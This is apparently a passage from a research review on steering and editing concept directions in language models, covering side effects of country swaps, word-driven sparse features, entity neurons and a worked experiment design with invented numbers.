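The good results on memory questions have two limitations. Goyal and Daumé included such questions in the training examples and chose the steering strength partly to preserve accuracy on them, so the test shows that steering can spare facts when researchers plan for it. Overall accuracy would also stay the same if steering corrected 20 answers and broke 20 others, so it can miss changes to individual answers.

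In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured side effects in a way that stops gains on one test from cancelling losses on another. They squared the change on each test outside the target behaviour, averaged the squares and took the square root, so a gain of 10 points on one test and a loss of 10 on another count as a side effect of 10, not zero. They applied this measure to five steering methods and three models, using 18 datasets.

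Side effects on reasoning were below 2 percent on average, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Effects on social behaviour and moral or political judgement were larger, at over 10 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 percent in the other two models. The direction of a side effect depended on both the model and the steering method. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. When the researchers steered Llama against unsupported claims, one method made it more faithful to supplied texts and another made it less faithful.

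Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering setting that changed predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. They also tried steering only when the prompt's internal vector resembled those of the target prompts, which usually reduced side effects compared with unfiltered steering. This worked poorly for social bias because ordinary prompts were similar enough to the target prompts to trigger the edit. If an edit targeted France, conditional steering could leave the answer to a question about boiling water unchanged, but it would be less reliable for a question about Germany if the model represents the two countries similarly.

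Fine-tuning can also change what steering affects. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a workshop paper on social bias, steering suppressed stereotypical answers in pretrained models as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Testing steering on one version of a model is therefore weak evidence of how it will affect another version.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, found that steering along a behaviour direction can change factual answers. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training, using 20 questions and answers for each. Accuracy on reworded questions rose from about 6 to 93 percent, but the model also began to hallucinate more. When they steered it against hallucination strongly enough to restore the original hallucination rate, accuracy on the new facts fell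 to 37 percent.

Chen and Arditi had expected teaching new facts to increase hallucination, because stating a new fact and inventing one both require the model to produce something outside its original knowledge. Steering against hallucination could therefore suppress both. This steering also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, so some of the facts may have been lost through general damage to the model. The accuracy score does not distinguish false answers from admissions of ignorance, which would be a milder side effect.

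They also tried steering the model during training instead of afterwards. At the strength needed to bring hallucination back to its original level, the model kept 79 percent accuracy on the new facts, and its MMLU accuracy did not fall. The model could thus learn most of the new facts and still have a low hallucination rate, so much of the loss came from steering it while it answered.

### What country swaps do to other countries

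Few country-swap studies have tested the edited model on questions unrelated to the swapped countries. Deleting country features in Gemma 2 2B had little effect on answers to other questions. The main France-to-China test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did not include any unrelated questions. *JLence*, one programmer's replication of the swap on small open models, provides the most direct evidence because it included a question about Germany's capital.

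| Model | Germany's capital after the swap from France to China |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Berlin" fell from 48% to 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Beijing" stayed near 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | "Beijing" rose to 72% |

In the Gemma replication, the edit changed France's capital, language, continent and currency to China's, but it also replaced Germany with China. A researcher who tested only those four facts about France would have judged the swap a complete success. A larger model does not guarantee a cleaner edit, since the edit to France also changed Germany in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model but not in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With only one control question and one replication, these results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

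Overlap between the directions for France and Germany could explain the error, because swapping out one country also affects countries with similar directions. Suppose that the cosine between France and Germany is 0.6, that China's direction is perpendicular to both, and that the model's vector consists of 5 units of Germany. Its component along France is then 5 × 0.6 = 3. The swap replaces these 3 units of France with 3 units of China, which also lowers the component along Germany from 5 to 3.2. Germany and China are now almost equally strong, even though the prompt never mentioned France.

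In the same replication, swapping Spanish for French had a broader effect. The small models continued a Spanish passage in French, whereas Claude had kept writing in Spanish. The programmer suggests that such edits become more selective in much larger models, but the replication did not include any.

General benchmarks would be poor at detecting the error about Germany. If 15 questions in a 1,500-question test concerned other European countries, a swap that made the model get all 15 wrong would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. Removing J-lens directions from Claude showed that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can also miss a loss of recall. They are better at detecting severe damage from an edit that is too strong.

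Side effects outside these benchmarks can be large. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering against hallucination during training hardly changed MMLU accuracy and coherence but reduced compliance with harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points. Raj also found that settings within the limits on the three protected benchmarks could still reduce abilities those benchmarks did not cover. For a country swap, the most informative extra test would be to ask factual questions about similar countries, without answer options, and compare each answer with the unedited model's.

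## Separating the concept from words in the prompt

An edit can change the right facts, leave unrelated ones alone, and still depend on the prompt's wording. Suppose a direction changes the answer to "The currency of France is" from "euro" to "yen". It may fail on "The currency of the country where the Louvre stands is" if it depends on the word "France". It may also fail on multiple-choice questions if researchers built the direction from open-ended ones.

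### Answer labels and question formats

Researchers often build directions from multiple-choice questions, where the concept can get mixed up with the answer's label. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two chat models and 40 datasets, mostly about attitudes and personality. Each question had options (A) and (B), which in some datasets were "Yes" and "No". The direction was the average difference between the model's vectors at the desired option and at the other one. The desired answer was A in half the examples and B in the rest, so that the direction would not just stand for a letter.

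They measured the effect as the desired answer's score minus the other answer's, which equals the log-odds between the two. They steered at seven strengths, fitted a line to the results, and called the line's slope steerability. Despite the balanced examples, steering was often much more effective for one label than for the other. It worked better for A on one dataset and for B on another, and it was generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". On several datasets, steering moved almost half of the individual answers in the wrong direction.

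Balancing the examples does not remove the bias, because Tan and colleagues had already done that. Correcting for the model's initial preference for a letter does not remove it either, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. If a test of a country swap offers "yen" and "euro" as options, researchers should ask the question in both orders and report the results for each order separately.

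The format of the question can matter even more than the label. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared two kinds of vector for relations such as "antonym" in four Llama and Qwen models. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to the right answer. To find these heads, the researchers scrambled the examples in a prompt, restored one head's normal output at a time, and measured how much the right answer's probability rose. A concept vector comes from heads whose outputs are similar for prompts that share a relation, whatever the format of the prompts.

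Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one example, a prompt to Llama 3.1 70B mixed antonym pairs with English-French translation pairs and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation. The table shows which token gained the most probability when the researchers added a vector for "antonym".

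| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English, multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The fragment "su" is presumably the start of *sucré*, French for "sweet". The function vector therefore carried the language or layout of its source prompts as well as the relation. A researcher who tested the vector only on open-ended English questions would have seen the strongest effect in the table but would not have detected this carryover.

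The concept vectors were more consistent but usually weaker, and they had little effect on prompts that gave no examples of the relation. The two kinds of vector came from mostly different heads and shared at most four of their top 20. The components that most affect an answer may therefore not be the ones that represent the relation most consistently.

Country directions may behave differently from antonym directions, because France is an entity and "antonym" is a relation. But a France direction derived only from sentences like "The capital of France is" could easily capture something about that kind of sentence as well as the country. Averaging over different clues and questions, as the Claude researchers did for one of their probes, makes this less likely.

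### Features that a few words can activate

Sparse features can also respond to particular words more than their labels suggest. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity. They then found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning.

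Inserting the words made between 45 and 90 percent of the features significantly more active. These figures include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and each feature was classified by whichever of several insertion methods had the largest effect on it. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the share was 23 to 66 percent for the three main models.

Ma and colleagues then tested 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. For each feature, another language model generated a hypothesis about what it detected, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning in a way that should not activate it. The model classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down". The model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would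 probably have failed too.

A simple calculation suggests why training might favour words. Suppose a vector contains a cue that is the same in every example, with size a, and a part that varies from one example to the next, with total size b spread over many directions. If the autoencoder's directions match these exactly, a common sparsity penalty of strength λ reduces the size of each component c to

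max(|c| − λ/2, 0)

If a = 1, b = 1, λ = 0.4 and the varying part has 100 directions, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other components typically have size 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, so most become zero. By Ma and colleagues' theorem, at most about 5 percent of the varying part's squared length remains on average.

A country's name is a stable cue, but text can imply a country in many ways. A feature labelled "France" may therefore respond to the word and fail to activate on many descriptions of the country. Inserting "France" into other text doesn't show whether the feature represents the word or the country, because the word normally refers to the country and should activate a genuine France feature too. A better test would include text that uses the word in another sense, as in the name of the writer Anatole France, and text that describes the country without naming it.

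### What other names reveal

A person's name in a prompt can also suggest a country through its spelling. A model could complete "The native language of Kenji Morishita is" with "Japanese" without knowing anything about a person of that name. It could guess his nationality in the same way, and from that his country's capital and currency. If researchers steered a model from France to Japan on a prompt about Jean-Pierre Dubois, the name might still bias the answers towards France even after the edit had replaced the country concept.

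Invented names offer a way to measure this kind of guessing. In *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), researchers built two matching sets of documents, one about real people and places and the other with the same facts under invented names. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They measured the benefit of remembered facts as

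KA = P_real − P_invented

where each P is the model's performance on one of the two sets. When the model has no documents to consult, its score on invented names should be close to chance, so KA measures what it remembers.

For nationality, the baseline should be the model's accuracy on invented names rather than chance, because a name can suggest where someone is from. Suppose a model answered "French" for 90 percent of real French people and for 70 percent of invented people with French-sounding names. Only 20 points of its score would require knowledge of the individuals. Gu and colleagues replaced people's names with other names for people and city names with other names for cities, but this test would also require the new names to match the originals in apparent origin, so "Caleb Ardent" would not be a suitable replacement for a Japanese name.

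### A flag in place of the name

A flag can identify a country without words. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, showed pictures of national flags to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images and text. They fitted a version of the Jacobian lens to the model and used it to replace the flag's country.

The first test was the usual swap between two name directions. When the prompt contained a Canadian flag, exchanging the amounts of the Canada and Australia directions made the model identify the country as Australia, but the model still gave the capital as "Ottawa".

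An edit along more directions produced "Canberra". To find these directions for a country, Huang and Wang took the model's vector for its flag and subtracted the average vector for other countries. They then approximated the difference as a weighted sum of lens directions, choosing at each step the one that best matched what remained. For Canada, the five largest weights were on the directions for "Canada", "Canadian", "maple" and the fragments ".c" and "bc". They combined 25 directions for each of the two countries and used an interchange intervention to copy only the part of the vector along these directions from a run with the Australian flag.

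Directions for about eight forms of the country's name, including adjectives and translations, changed fewer than half of the capitals the model gave, whereas five directions per country from the step-by-step method changed nearly all of them. The model therefore seems to look up the capital partly from information about the country that lies outside the directions for its name.

Huang and Wang excluded the words of the answers when they chose the directions, which makes a direct push towards "Canberra" less likely. But the copied part came from a run on the same question about the Australian flag. In the late layers, the vector from that run could already contain part of the answer, and the chosen directions need not be perpendicular to that part. The edit covered every layer, so some of its success may come from copying the answer.

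Replacing Ireland with Tunisia also changed the model's answer for the capital from "Dublin" to "Tunis" and for the currency code from EUR to TND. Four of the six associated facts changed to Tunisia's values, but the internet domain and telephone calling code did not. Across 51 pairs of countries, the larger sets of directions changed most answers, with calling codes the least reliable. Copying the whole vector changed every answer correctly, so the chosen directions missed some of the information the model used.

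Some questions required a further step, such as naming the region that contains the capital. When Greece replaced Canada, the answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". But when Jamaica replaced Denmark, the capital's airport code changed from CPH to Singapore's SIN instead of Kingston's KIN. Adding directions for the capital to those for the country made the right final answer more common. All of these questions concerned the flag's country, so the experiments do not show whether unrelated facts stayed the same.

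Huang and Wang also ran the capital question with a plain grey image, so that neither the text nor the picture identified a country. When they copied in the country part of the vector from a run with a flag, using 35 directions, the model gave the right capital in about 85 percent of cases. Removing that part from the run with the flag rarely spoiled the answer. The model gave the right capital when the part was added and failed to give it when the part was removed in only 15 percent of cases. Country directions can therefore be enough to produce a fact, even though the model usually still gives that fact when they are removed.

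### One neuron in place of the name

Another way to remove the name is to put a meaningless letter in its place. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single MLP neurons that identify people, places and other entities. They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of" and "The location of" followed by a name, and scored each neuron at the name's last token:

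S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation of the activation)

after adjusting for the neuron's activity on general prompts. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly to the entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. The researchers call the top neuron for an entity its entity cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 percent of the cells for 200 well-known entities were in the first six of 28 layers.

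Reversing Barack Obama's cell and tripling its strength lowered the score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12. The score for Donald Trump hardly changed. The researchers substituted names the model had never seen to estimate how likely the answers would be for an unknown person. This partly corrects for guessing, though a good substitute would also have to suggest the same nationality. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed similar checks.

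They then asked questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?" At the token "X", they set the vector to an average over many entities and activated one entity's cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer when the prompt contained the name, the first token of the right answer was among the five most likely tokens 63.3 percent of the time. The rate was 1.8 percent with the average vector alone, and the same with another entity's cell activated. The researchers chose the best strength separately for each entity, so the rate with one fixed strength would probably be lower.

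This result combines all question types, so it does not show which facts about a country returned or whether the capital and currency returned together. The method was also much less successful in other models, working for 23 of 37 suitable entities in OLMo-7B, 12 of 33 in OpenLLaMA-7B, and only 5 of 40 in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Yona and colleagues argue that the cells represent identities rather than strings of letters. The same cell responded to "Paris" in several scripts, and to most misspellings of "Barack Obama". But some entries in their list of cells suggest the opposite. Madrid shares its cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. In each pair the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token. Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, though, so names with the same last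 word don't always share a cell.

A related problem is that the cells are in early layers, where the residual stream mostly identifies the current token. Activating a cell at "X" may therefore restore much of the effect of reading the name. Later layers could then retrieve facts as usual, as with replacing a name's vectors in STEM. The experiment shows that the written name is unnecessary, but not whether the cells represent the entity or an internal copy of its name.

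### Cities known only by a code

Both of these methods take their values from runs where the prompt contains a flag or a name. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead learned vectors for cities that appeared only under codes such as "City 12345". The training questions gave the distance and compass direction between the coded city and other cities around the world. The researchers kept the original weights of the model, Gemma 3 12B, and trained only a single vector, which they added at the tokens of the code.

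They then asked the model, with this vector in place, for the city's real name and other facts about it. The model answered some of these questions correctly, although the training examples had covered only distances and directions. For Tokyo, this worked in layers 14 to 16. The reported accuracy combines the name with the other facts, so it does not show whether the model also got the country, language or currency right.

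The training data make a leaked answer much less likely than in the other tests. No example stated the city's name, language or currency, so nothing in training would specifically push the vector towards those words. The model had to connect a location to a city it had learned about in earlier training. However, the training questions named other cities. A vector that represented "close to Osaka" would often be enough for the model to name Japan as the country, even if it had not identified Tokyo.

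There is also an obvious direction to compare with the learned one:

v = mean(h at "Tokyo") − h at "City 12345"

This direction also worked well in early layers. But the learned vectors were usually very different from it, and training the same vector from different random starting values produced vectors with little in common. Many directions can apparently lead the model to the same facts, so one that works is not necessarily the direction the model uses when it processes "Tokyo".

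The study also trained small additions to the model's weights on the same tasks. On the tasks checked, what these additions contributed pointed in almost the same direction at every token, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Adding a vector only at the code avoids this and should leave the model's output unchanged on prompts without the code.

### Clues for building the direction

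A concept's name can enter an experiment through the prompts researchers use to build a direction and the questions they ask later. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) builds each direction from lists of clues, as in a guessing game. One list for "bank" reads "money, finance, teller, account", and the matching list for "treasury" reads "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep the subject the same. The direction is the average difference between the model's vectors at the end of the two kinds of list.

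Filters remove lists that contain either word, a variant of it or a near-synonym. They also remove pairs whose lists differ a lot in length. Another filter removes pairs whose lists can't be distinguished using the model's vectors. About 130 of the original 500 pairs typically remain.

The researchers compared the clue directions with the difference between the two words' embeddings, which depends only on the words themselves. They made both directions the same length and added them at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B. On prompts that already suggested the target concept, a judge rated the improvement in the model's text at 1.28 out of 2 for the clue directions and 0.43 for the embedding differences. On unrelated prompts, the clue directions raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text, by 0.08, while the embedding differences raised it by 1.42. Part of this gap may arise because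 an embedding difference belongs at the start of the model, not at layer 11.

A direction computed from clues can still encode the word that the clues leave out. The prompts ask the model to guess that word, and the researchers record the vector just before the answer, when it may already encode the likely output, such as "bank". Recording the vector from a comparatively early layer reduces this risk. For France and Japan, the two lists of clues might share "museum" and "cuisine" and differ in "baguette" and "sushi". The filters should then exclude "French" and "Japanese", along with "euro", "yen" and the other answers that the researchers plan to test.

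### A worked experiment with invented numbers

The following illustrative experiment, with invented numbers, tests how much of a country edit's effect remains when the prompt does not contain the country's name. The direction v is the average vector for Japan minus the average vector for France, both computed from lists of clues. Researchers add αv at the token that identifies the country and every token after it, then repeat each run with random directions of the same length.

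They ask three questions, each with a named and an implied prompt:

| Question | Named prompt | Implied prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "This country is France. Its name is" | "The country where the Louvre stands is" |
| Currency | "The currency of France is" | "The currency of the country where the Louvre stands is" |
| Unrelated fact | "In France, water at sea level boils at a Celsius temperature of" | The same, with "In the country where the Louvre stands" |

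The score for each prompt is the log-odds of one answer over another, using natural logarithms:

L = log P(new answer) − log P(old answer)

For the currency, these answers are "yen" and "euro". For the unrelated fact, they are "212" and "100", so a rise in L means that the edit is damaging the right answer. The effect E is L with steering minus L without it. The net effect N subtracts the average effect of the random directions:

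N = E(France to Japan) − E(random)

| Question | Prompt | L before steering | E, France to Japan | E, random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Named | −8 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Name | Implied | −6 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Currency | Named | −7 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Currency | Implied | −6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Unrelated fact | Named | −5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated fact | Implied | −5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The part of the effect that survives without the name is

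N(implied) / N(named)

The ratio is 8/10, or 80 percent, for the country's name and 4/8, or 50 percent, for the currency. It isn't meaningful for the boiling point, because both net effects are close to zero.

On the named prompt, steering raises the log-odds of "yen" over "euro" from −7 to 2, so the answer changes to "yen". On the implied prompt, it raises them from −6 to −1, so "euro" stays ahead. Counting only top answers would miss this second increase, which is about half as large as the first.

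For the unrelated fact, the probability of "212" relative to "100" rises from 0.7 to 2.2 percent on the named prompt. The random directions raise it to 1.8 percent, so most of this damage comes from the size of the edit.

The model may favour the right currency less strongly when a prompt only implies the country, so a surviving share of 50 percent does not show that the word "France" caused the other half of the effect. To check, researchers can run the model without steering on two prompts about Japan, one that names the country and one that mentions Himeji Castle instead. Suppose the log-odds of "yen" over "euro" are 9 on the named prompt and 4 on the implied one, which is 16 and 10 higher than on the matching prompts about France. If steering raises the log-odds on the France prompts by 8 and 4, it achieves 50 percent of the full change on the named prompt (8/16) and 40 percent on the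 implied one (4/10). By this measure, 80 percent of the steering effect survives (40/50).

Editing at too early a layer could also lower the result. If the model does not yet represent the Louvre as being in France, later layers may add France after the edit. Repeating the experiment at several layers would show whether this happens. The share can also exceed 100 percent, since the word "France" in the named prompt may still lead the model to favour "euro" after the edit.

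### Controls for the experiment

The remaining effect cannot come from the word "France" in the prompt, but the direction could still represent the word "Japan" rather than the country. To test this, researchers need a word that names a country and also means something else, such as "Turkey" or "China". They could build one direction from sentences about the country Turkey and another from sentences about the bird, such as "Turkey dries out quickly in the oven". Starting the sentence with "Turkey" capitalizes it, which keeps the token the same. For the bird direction, they would subtract the average for similar sentences about chicken.

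Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the country direction raises "lira" over "euro" by 4 on implied prompts about France, and that the bird direction of equal length raises it by 1. About 3 of the 4 units then depend on the country. If both directions raised it by 4, the word alone could explain the effect. In the first layers the two directions will probably be similar, because the vectors there mostly identify the token. Their effects should differ only after the model has used the rest of the sentence to work out the word's meaning.

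Researchers should also describe each implied country in several wordings. "The country where the Louvre stands" contains a French name, which could favour "euro", while "The country that gave the United States the Statue of Liberty" contains no French name. If five wordings gave net effects of 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1, the average would be 4, as in the table, but the effect would depend heavily on the wording. Researchers should report the figure for each wording and use only wordings for which the unsteered model answers correctly.

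To test whether the direction for Japan works by adding "yen", researchers would replace the direction for "euro" with the one for "yen" at the same tokens and layers, then ask the model for both the currency and the capital. The figures in this invented example are the rise in the log-odds of the Japanese answer over the French one.

| Edit | Currency | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| France to Japan | 4 | 5 |
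| Euro to yen | 6 | 0.5 |

Here the answer swap hardly changes the capital's score, so an added "yen" could not explain why the country edit affects both questions. If the answer swap also raised that score by 5, both edits would probably be pushing the model towards Japanese words in general. Comparing "yen" with "Tokyo" on each question would help to separate such a general shift from one that depends on the question. The Claude researchers also measured the depth at which each swap takes effect, and their results are further evidence of a lookup.

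The experiment should include countries that do not share a currency, unlike France and Germany. France and Japan have different currencies but are still not ideal, because an edit that removed Europe in general would also make "euro" less likely. Japan, Thailand and Poland use the yen, the baht and the złoty, which gives six ordered pairs with different currencies. A direction from Japan to Thailand is especially useful, because a general push towards Asia would not favour "baht" over "yen".
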